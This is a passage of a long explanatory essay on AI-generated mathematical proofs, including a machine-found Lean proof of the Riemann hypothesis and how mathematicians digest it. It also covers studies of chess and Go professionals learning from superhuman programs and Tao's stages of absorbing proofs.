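This limit is far too rough for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge looked for a sharper one in the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov counted points by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 points. But if every point is a zero of multiplicity 10, as 3 is for (x − 3)¹⁰, each counts as ten zeros, so there can be at most ten points.

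Stepanov used derivatives to guarantee the multiplicity, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge uses a chain of "theta lifts" instead. A theta function is an infinite sum such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are squares, and it has many hidden symmetries. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. Each lift in the chain plays the role of one more degree of multiplicity.

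The divisibility comes from inert primes, which are primes that don't factor in a larger number system. In the Gaussian integers, for example, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3 and 7 are inert. Derivatives of suitable theta functions are divisible by high powers of inert primes.

Where Chebyshev's argument has one whole number, the new proof has a large family of functions, and it measures the volume they span. Three results fit together:

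1. Certain chains of m lifts produce unusually small functions. How small depends on m and on R, the error in a weighted count of inert primes.
2. Shifted copies of these functions fill almost the whole space, so the family as a whole has a small volume.
3. The volume can't be too small, for much the same reason that a positive whole number can't be less than 1.

A parallelogram shows why a volume can have a minimum. If its sides are arrows with whole-number coordinates (a, b) and (c, d), its area is |ad − bc|. Unless the arrows are parallel, this is a positive whole number, so the area is at least 1.

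The largest terms in the two limits on the volume cancel, which leaves an inequality where m × R is at most the sum of various errors. A longer chain makes the left side larger, but it also adds errors that grow like m². As a simplified example, suppose the errors add up to X + m², where X is the size of the numbers under study. Then R is at most X/m + m. If X is a million, chains of 100 and 10,000 lifts both limit R to 10,100, while a chain of 1,000 limits it to 2,000. The best length is √X, which limits R to about √X, the size the Riemann hypothesis requires. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge wrote that the suggestion would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

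The last step uses a limit on R to draw a conclusion about the zeros. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, proves a version of it in a six-page note of December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. As MeteoWeb explains, Holtz takes a weighted sum over inert primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. The sample at j⁴ has a weight of 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so each sample represents the numbers between it and the next. A zero away from the critical line would make the sum swing further and further in both directions. A certain upper bound on the average is enough to rule out such a zero, without a lower bound, because the upward swings alone would exceed it.

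This outline leaves out most of the difficulty. To show that the volume can't be too small, the proof has to control the denominators of certain numbers at every prime, which requires some of the deepest parts of modern number theory. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of recent work on the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, reacting to an AI-made breakdown of the code, thought it contained practically everything the field had produced in 50 years.

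### The expositions

| Exposition | Pages | AI's part | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubinstein's draft of November 22 | 265 | Help from Claude, Codex and Gemini | Readable proofs of several intermediate results |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 | A large share of the work | A full independent review by people |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's version | 1,155 | A large share of the work | A full independent review by people |
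| Holtz's note | 6 | Help from ChatGPT | A proof of the central inequality |

Rubinstein has also written a 45-page guide, a more realistic place to start than any of the long versions. Root.cz reports that readers can use the two longest texts to follow the argument step by step and compare it with the checked code. This makes it easier to catch mismatches like those alleged in the Navier–Stokes paper.

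Soon after the announcement, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, estimated that mathematicians could shorten the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000. By the end of November, two versions were not much longer than 1,000 pages. But Saha meant pages that people can read and understand, and nobody has yet reported working through either version. Even at ten pages a day, reading 1,155 pages would take almost four months.

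Holtz proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows from an inequality, using only results known before November 20, but says openly that the inequality itself rests on the Lean proof. MeteoWeb's description of the note as a distillation of the proof's logical core therefore seems too generous. Mathematicians already had many statements of this kind. The one that Lagarias published in 2002 needs only the divisors of whole numbers, but no one has learned from it why the hypothesis is true. Holtz's criterion is more useful because it comes from an argument that works, so a reader who masters the six pages knows which inequality to study next.

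### Three other results from 2026

In October OpenAI proved a weaker statement, a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". One version of the argument excludes zeros with a real part above 11/12, and another lowers the bound to 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. When estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴, a bound of 11/12 allows errors of around 10²², 7/8 allows around 10²¹, and the full hypothesis allows about 10¹².

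The argument for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis shrank from 49 pages to half a page. Such a short proof has to cite known theorems, so it helps only readers who already know them, but it helps those readers a great deal. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists some of the work that followed. Alex Kontorovich developed a direct Lean proof for the zeta function, and two other people formalized refinements of the 7/8 result. Someone named Murphy used OpenAI's theorem in proofs about class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorization fails in a number system. Murphy's proofs can use the theorem without anyone understanding why it holds, but refining a result usually requires a person or machine to work with the argument.

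The second case began in August with a theorem that more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. Anthropic published the paper with Claude as its author. Jarred Sumner had posed the problem and guided the work, and Ralph Furman and Alpöge took responsibility for communicating the result.

In November, Ye (2026) proved the result again in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, using two 26-year-old papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and the other by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. All three mathematicians had been at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 2000. Ye showed that people could have combined the papers at the time.

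Ye's proof ends with a short count of N zeros, of which n are simple (multiplicity 1) and lie on the line. Ye defines a total that depends on the differences between zeros. The first ingredient shows that this total can be reduced to about 1.3275N. The second shows that it is at least n + 2(N − n), which counts each simple zero on the line once and every other zero twice. So 2N − n is at most about 1.3275N, which means that n is at least about 0.6725N, or 67.25% of the zeros.

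*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites another new proof, by Lamzouri, and an improvement to 67.35 per cent, by Knausgård. The proof of the full hypothesis then showed that every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line, but it doesn't show that they are all simple. Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had proved in 2013 that at least 19/27 of them, or 70.4 per cent, are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true, so that bound now holds unconditionally.

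The third case, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, needed no shortening. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which calculate a new point from a given one using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this stretching is the same everywhere, and not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first, so the first never sends two points to the same place. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the counterexample, which Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5. It is a map of degree 7 in three dimensions that sends different points to the same place. It also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

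Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample in moments by calculating the determinant and substituting two points. In July, Tao took up the more interesting question of how anyone could have thought of it, in a post titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. "Digestion" is his word for how mathematicians simplify, explain and absorb a result after someone has proved it. He noted that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the example. So even a discovery that fits on a page and anyone can check may need explaining.

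These cases suggest that the length of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. The two-thirds theorem used ideas that specialists had known for decades. But the cases may make machine proofs look easier to understand than they usually are. All three started from something much shorter than the Riemann proof, and people chose to write about them because they had become clear.

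### How mathematicians reacted

The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao saying "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. He compared the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves a barren landscape. Understanding AI reported that he had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

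The remark about learning accurately described the first days, but the one about a barren landscape is more doubtful. People kept studying the zeros after August's theorem, and more than a hundred contributors joined the effort to trim the Riemann code. There is also now a candidate for the new connection Tao had hoped for, between Stepanov's multiplicity and chains of theta lifts. Interest can still fade, as it did in foliations, even though Thurston's theorems about them were also correct.

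The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects other reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible exposition first. Maksym Radziwiłł, whom Alpöge thanks in his note, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. James Maynard was more hopeful, saying the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

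Conrad and Granville have a point about the state of the code. Adding comments and a licence would have taken Alpöge little effort and saved other people a lot of work. But if he had waited to release the proof until he understood all of it, he would have kept it from the people best able to explain it. Five days after the release there was a version less than 0.5% as long as the original, and within two weeks there were several expositions. Tao mentioned one advantage, that there is at least a human author to consult. Alpöge can help with the overall strategy, which he guided, but less with the parts where he could no longer follow Claude.

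### Whether anyone has reused the method

The best evidence that people understand the proof would be that they can do something new with it. The closest example so far is an extension that the company Axiom Math announced on November 29. It covers the Dedekind zeta functions of two broad families of number systems. These functions do for larger number systems what the zeta function does for the whole numbers. The extension would be new for many of these systems, but not for the Gaussian integers, because their zeta function is the product of the ordinary one and another that Alpöge's theorem already covers.

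An independent check the next day confirmed that Axiom Math's code compiles. But the proof assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and Root.cz reports that someone still has to verify that their formal versions match the published theorems.

The extension is also close to the original result. Alpöge wrote in his note that he expected the method to go further in this direction with more time. By early December nobody appeared to have applied it to a different kind of problem, though only two weeks had passed. Axiom Math's extension may not show that people have learned the method, since it is unclear how much of the work the company's AI did.

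## Whether people can learn new ideas from superhuman game programs

Two weeks was too short to tell whether mathematicians could learn a new method from the Riemann proof. Chess and Go players have had much longer to study machines that far surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in March 2016.

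Games are a useful test because complete game records exist from before and after superhuman programs appeared, and a strong program can grade every move in them. But a machine's move is easier to communicate than a mathematical discovery. A Go move is one of at most 361 points, so specifying it takes less than nine bits, and nobody has to learn new definitions first. The hard part is learning why the move is good and when to play something like it. Games therefore test whether people can grasp a machine's ideas, but not whether they could cope with a message millions of lines long.

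### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, AlphaZero's neural network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the network that people don't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

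For each chess position, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found and selected concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
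2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with several worse ones, and searched for weights that give the preferred one a higher score at every step. If the network's numbers are (5, 2, 7) in the good continuation and (3, 2, 8) in a bad one, the weights (1, 0, 0) work, with scores of 5 and 3. Many other weights would too, so they chose those with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero.
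3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than a fifth of the relevant positions. It trained on some positions that illustrate the concept and then took a test on others. Schut and colleagues compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
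4. They tested whether the concept was new, by trying to rebuild its weights from patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in its response to human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, however many patterns they used.

The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 survived. The fourth step shows only that a concept is easier to find in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, so grandmasters might already know some of the surviving concepts but seldom get the chance to use them.

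### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

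| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed, which makes up for the apparent waste of a move. Several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally considered a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

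Nobody told the grandmasters what any of the concepts were. Schut and colleagues could describe only roughly what the puzzles for this concept had in common. So people can apparently learn part of a machine's idea from examples before anyone can put it into words. If understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad argues, the grandmasters gained some understanding, but they would have had trouble passing it on.

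The evidence is thin, however. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If studying had no effect, each of the ten scores that changed would be as likely to fall as to rise, and eight or more would rise about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated in the usual way from 13 such changes must be at least about 0.3.

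The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may have done better because they had warmed up or had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but they think players this strong look for unusual moves anyway. A better experiment would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as the student program's control trained on random positions. If those grandmasters improved just as much, they would have learned a vague lesson from AlphaZero about keeping an open mind rather than a set of new concepts.

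### Seventy years of professional Go

The Go records are a much larger sample. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. If KataGo's best move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the player's move scores 100 − 3 = 97.

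The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2016 and 2017. The analysis allows for differences between players, so the rise doesn't just reflect stronger newcomers. An ordinary move improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the total improvement is about 18 percentage points if the gains add up.

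A popular version of this finding overstates it. Karlsson wrote in an essay that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest professionals before AI, but later withdrew the claim as a misreading of the graph. The graph's lines showed the uncertainty in the average, which Karlsson had taken for the range of players.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the records. This point came earlier in games played after 2016. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage, and afterwards it was 0.09 points worse. By these figures, new moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones, although Scientific American reported that they had become better.

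Part of the improvement may have come from practice rather than new ideas. *Training with AI* (2023) found that early chess computers helped people improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. But better practice alone wouldn't explain why Go professionals abandoned old openings so quickly.

### Memorizing and understanding

Professionals could also have improved by memorizing what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

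- They left out the 40 per cent or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved as well.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence never seen before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which should catch out anyone reciting a sequence. These replies had improved too.
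- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they had been played before 2016. Human moves still looked almost as novel, so players weren't simply repeating games they had seen programs play.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorization, but a player can also memorize a sequence for one corner of the board and use it when the other three corners look new. Professionals have always done this. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. One sequence that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7 per cent of the total soon after the first strong program became public in February 2017. The combined share of the four most popular sequences, which had been 8 to 13 per cent for 15 years, rose to 37 per cent. By another measure, variety fell from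 the equivalent of 200 equally popular sequences to about 20.

So professionals abandoned the old sequences sooner, but often for the same few new ones. They also played these new sequences faster and used the time they saved on later parts of the game, where they couldn't prepare with a program. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a separate study of 749,190 moves by Choi, Kang and colleagues, found that moves had improved most early in the game, where memorizing also helps most.

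The strongest tenth of players changed more than the weakest tenth. By 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8 per cent of the sequences the strongest players used and 52.6 per cent of those the weakest used. Choi and colleagues argue that the programs don't explain their moves, so only the best players can work out why a sequence is good and how to follow it up. That is plausible, but the best players may just prepare more thoroughly.

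Go players took openings on trust before AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that had become popular by the early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. Beheim studied 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had only a modest and brief effect on the choice of the first moves. Players may now trust machines about openings as they once trusted famous players.

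Two studies from 2026 look for signs of understanding beyond the opening. *Matilda* (2026) compares models that predict a player's next move with and without the results of a KataGo search. The search results hardly improve predictions for amateurs but do improve them for professionals, which suggests that professionals calculate more. If professionals had merely started repeating KataGo's moves from memory, the search results should help more for games from 2025 than for those from 2014 and 2015. The study found no significant difference, but its models had only about 40,000 professional moves to train on, so it could have missed a small one.

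Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They placed a stone at random and used the Go program KataGo to find groups and areas whose prospects changed together. Where these links are strong, a player can't settle one fight without affecting others. The links in professional games are stronger than they used to be, and are now close to those in the programs' games. General improvement in play doesn't explain the change, because among amateurs the links get weaker as players get better.

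Superhuman programs may not have caused the whole change, because the links began to strengthen around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. People also haven't learned to manage these positions as well as machines do. In balanced games, people's error rate climbs steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

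How often a player agrees with a program is weak evidence of whether the player copies it. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. That is no higher than the 40 per cent rate of agreement that Shin and colleagues found for professional moves since 1950, most of them played before AlphaGo, though their figure covers only the first 60 moves of a game.

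### How much of the gap remains

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, starting with two stones already on the board, a handicap worth about 18.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won 2–1. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

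His first win combined memory with judgement. He followed a sequence popularized by AlphaGo for more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for surprises. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how he then cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two at move 102 and won the fight that followed. He could not have learned to do that from a memorized sequence. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of this strength in practice, even with two stones.

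Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional player, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would hardly have been enough. If he is right, the best player has gained more than one stone from AI and is still about two behind. This is a guess based on three games by one person, and Shin Jin-seo wasn't confident that he could win regularly with two stones. The Korea Times also reports that the gap between the best people and the best programs has kept widening since 2016 because the programs improved faster.

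This partly supports the communication argument. The programs kept getting stronger, but people learned only part of what the programs had found, and much of the change in openings came within a few years. However, the argument doesn't explain why professionals improved at all after 66 years of almost no progress. They had the same memories and the same number of hours to study as before. Each hour of study helped them more because a machine had found better things to learn, a possibility the argument leaves out.

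People might have learned more if the programs had explained their moves better. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that players seem to make better decisions when they can observe a program's reasoning. For most of the past decade, players have had to work out the reasons for a program's moves themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now justify their moves in English and suggests this may speed up learning. Researchers still need to test such explanations on players to find out whether it does.

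People can't learn some of the machines' advantage, because it comes from calculation. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, while a person considers them one at a time. This matters a great deal in Go, because players must face each new position without help. It matters less in mathematics, because a result stays proved even if it took an enormous search, and mathematicians can leave further searches to the machine.

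## How mathematicians absorb results, and what changes when proofs are abundant

Mathematicians take longer to absorb a new idea than Go players, who can try out a machine's idea in their next game. Other people usually have to read a proof, explain it and fit it into what the field already knows before anyone can easily build on it.

### From a proof to a textbook

Tao (2026) divides this process into five stages in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and adds a stage whenever he sees how a field could reach the goal and still fail.

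1. Somebody finds a proof. This takes ideas and a lot of searching, and it has traditionally earned most of the prestige.
2. Somebody verifies it. Without this stage, the literature would fill up with wrong proofs. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Referees used to do all the checking, but proof assistants can now do much of it.
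3. Somebody writes it up so that others can follow it. This is usually the author's job, and it requires knowing what readers already understand and where they will get stuck.
4. Other mathematicians accept it, which for Tao includes digesting the result and using it in their own work. Editors and referees, who are mostly volunteers and get little credit, do part of this. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they can't do the digesting for their readers.
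5. The field works it into the standard theory. People restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao calls this canonicalization.

Tao warns that authors can overdo the third stage. Authors tend to fuss over the parts of a proof they found hard, perhaps with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which helps readers see where to slow down. If an AI polishes every paragraph equally, the text becomes easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao came to understand how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers, which had frustrated him when he was young.

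The last stage is the slowest because it needs broad agreement. Often nobody can tell how generally a theorem should be stated until people have tried it on several problems, and then they have to agree on definitions. The history of sums of two squares shows how long this can take. Diophantus, who probably lived in the third century, already knew that 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways because it is the product of 5 and 13, but Carl Friedrich Gauss didn't publish his work on the Gaussian integers, which make the reason clear, until 1832.

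Tao considers this stage the most valuable of the five. Many applications become feasible only after it, and AI models learned mathematics from the textbooks and theories it produced. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, agrees that AI doesn't speed up the deliberation, but thinks it can shorten the time each person needs to learn enough to take part.

### What happens when only the early stages speed up

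Most mathematical institutions, including journals, prizes and hiring committees, developed when proofs were scarce. Tao expects that, without changes in policy and culture, proofs will become abundant and pile up at each later stage, a condition he calls "proof indigestion".

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a field used to find 100 proofs a year, and every stage could keep up. AI then raises the number of proofs to 1,000 a year, and computers can verify them all. AI also helps somewhat with the later stages, but much less:

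| Stage | Proofs arriving each year | Proofs it can handle each year | Proofs waiting after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Clear write-up | 1,000 | 400 | 3,000 |
| Acceptance | 400 | 150 | 1,250 |
| Standard theory | 150 | 110 | 200 |

After five years, the field has 5,000 new proofs and has worked 550 of them into its standard theory. It finds ten times as many proofs as before but absorbs only a tenth more. If AI can now write up all 1,000 new proofs each year, the backlog of proofs waiting to be written up stops growing, but the proofs wait for referees and readers instead, and the field still absorbs 110 a year.

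This leaves out how much each result is worth, as does the communication argument it seems to strongly support. Mathematicians used to absorb every proof they found, and now they can choose the best 110 out of 1,000. But someone has to identify the best ones without studying all 1,000, and nobody yet knows how well people or machines can do that.

### Signs that proofs are piling up

The best evidence about the first stage comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. In the second batch, four AI systems using models that were public in late May 2026 attempted ten problems from a wide range of fields, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, the referees considered at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only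 minor revisions. Collas puts the computing cost at $10 to $1,000 a problem. The experts had up to 40 solutions to judge, so even this small test took a lot of human work.

Nobody had organized the refereeing in advance for the first batch, in February. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Daniel Litt's estimate that AI systems correctly solved six to eight of those ten problems across all attempts combined. But the systems also produced a lot of nonsense, and OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were right until outside mathematicians had looked at them.

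By August, according to Tao, people had submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to sites like the Erdős problems site, which collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for them. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. Scientific American reports that journal editors are also receiving more AI proofs than they can vet.

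AI companies' releases have grown quickly. On August 1 OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems, and in October it released 722 papers at once. A referee who properly read one paper per working week, which would be fast, would need more than 14 years to get through the October release alone. Lean could do some of the checking, but checking is only the second stage.

This evidence shows that people can now generate a proof without having the time or knowledge to take it further. It doesn't measure how fast the queues are growing, and Tao points out that the literature was already expanding and referees were overworked before AI.

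### Whether a proof that nobody can explain is finished

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

Tao's reason is that mathematicians want to develop theories, train students and understand the world, as well as solve problems. In the past, a person who solved a hard problem usually advanced these other goals too, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. AI companies now have strong incentives to raise that number, and he expects it to become a worse measure as they do.

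Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, explains why mathematicians did not need such a rule before. Publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify who had contributed to it and show that somebody understood it, because nobody could produce a deep theorem without understanding it. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September separated these functions. About ten thousand AI agents produced 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean in 88 hours, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly said they had read it all. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster had used AI in joint work with Alpöge on the same subject, and he explained the main ideas of that work to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

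Tao's rule is less strict than it may sound. Appel and Haken would have met it, because they could explain the strategy of their proof, but in November Alpöge couldn't explain the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out, so he would have failed. If the rule applies to journals, though, he could still have posted his files online for others to study, as he did. The rule would only delay when the proof counts as a finished contribution.

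David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, is more pessimistic about the incentives. He argues that the profession rewards people for theorems, although their new concepts matter more. He says he owes his best-known result, which settled a classical problem in his field, to a definition he had found earlier. Rewarding theorems worked tolerably well while people could hardly ever solve a major problem without inventing a concept, but AI may be able to solve such problems without inventing one.

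Bessis's main example is Math Inc's formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, part of the work that won her the Fields Medal. The proof is 200,000 lines long and lacks a clear set of definitions and lemmas that other proofs could use. Volunteers had been working for years on one that had them. Math Inc now has the credit for being first, so there is little reward left for turning its code into something that fits Mathlib.

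Bessis therefore expects formal mathematics to split into two layers: Mathlib, which people can read and build on, and "Mathslop", his name for a mass of results known to be true through proofs that no human has ever understood. In the same April 2026 essay, he imagined a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He didn't expect exactly this to happen, but seven months later Alpöge released a proof more than eight times as long.

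The boundary between the layers may be easier to cross than Bessis thought. In April he rated AI models' ability to turn raw formal proofs into good library mathematics as barely above zero. Claude's rewriting of the Riemann proof suggests they can do considerably more than that, but it doesn't show that a model can do the whole job, since nobody has turned the compact version into general tools for other proofs.

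Bessis also gives a reason to think that neglecting the readable layer would eventually slow discovery. He suspects that many open problems could be solved just by connecting ideas already in the literature, and he calls this stock of unmade connections the Overhang. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, while an AI model can learn from millions. The theorem that two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line may be an example, since Ye later derived it from two old papers. People who make such a connection usually introduce new concepts and questions, which creates material for later connections. A machine that only proves theorems would use up the Overhang without adding much to it.

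Collas, who regards understanding as the product of mathematics and theorems as its residue, describes a similar dependence as a loop. Mathematicians use their understanding to choose questions and definitions. Their work on those questions leaves theorems behind, and people gain new understanding when they return to the theorems. A machine that delivers only theorems does not complete the loop. When OpenAI published its ten solutions in August, it included Lean code and an account of how the model had found each one. But readers had no co-author to write to, invite to a seminar or ask why the argument took one route rather than another.

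Collas borrows "absorptive capacity" from economics, where it means the ability to use knowledge that others have produced. People build this ability by doing research themselves. A country that stops training mathematicians because machines supply the theorems might therefore be unable to do much with those theorems.

### Whether machines will explain as well as they prove

These worries are greatest if machines remain much worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, asks in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) why anyone should assume this. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind raised the same doubt in the interviews that HeadTopics summarises. He expects AI to overtake people at both producing and interpreting proofs. Although he is an expert, language models already patiently explain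 things to him that he doesn't know, and he sees no reason why they couldn't explain a complicated new proof in the same way.

Recent evidence favours Doğan and Brown. The First Proof referees judged exposition as well as correctness, and some solutions passed. AI also did much of the shortening and explaining of the Riemann proof in the two weeks after its release. But a computer can check a proof far more easily than an explanation, and models could learn to explain old mathematics from centuries of textbooks, which don't yet exist for a really new theory.

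Tao says AI will probably become considerably better at exposition, and Bessis thinks machines will probably surpass people at every part of mathematics eventually. So they disagree with Doğan and Brown mostly about how soon this will happen and what to do in the meantime. Tao also thinks good exposition can encourage acceptance but not ensure it, because other people still have to read it and decide what to do with it. But better explanations would save each of those readers time, so they should speed up the later stages too.

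If Doğan and Brown are right, mathematicians can reply that acceptance should wait for the explanation. Waiting does little harm if a good explanation is likely within months. If it isn't, accepting the proof would add a result that nobody can teach or extend. In the meantime, people could still cite the verified theorem and say that nobody understands the proof yet. A machine's explanation would satisfy Tao's rule once an author had learned enough from it to give the talk.

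Timothy Nguyen, also at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. Since people have always chosen what to understand, Nguyen sees verified machine proofs as another tool. Individual mathematicians do work this way, but one who relies on the classification can ask a specialist about any part of it, including whether a method in it would work elsewhere. With an unexplained machine proof, there may be no specialist to ask.

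### Whether people will keep the skill and the motive

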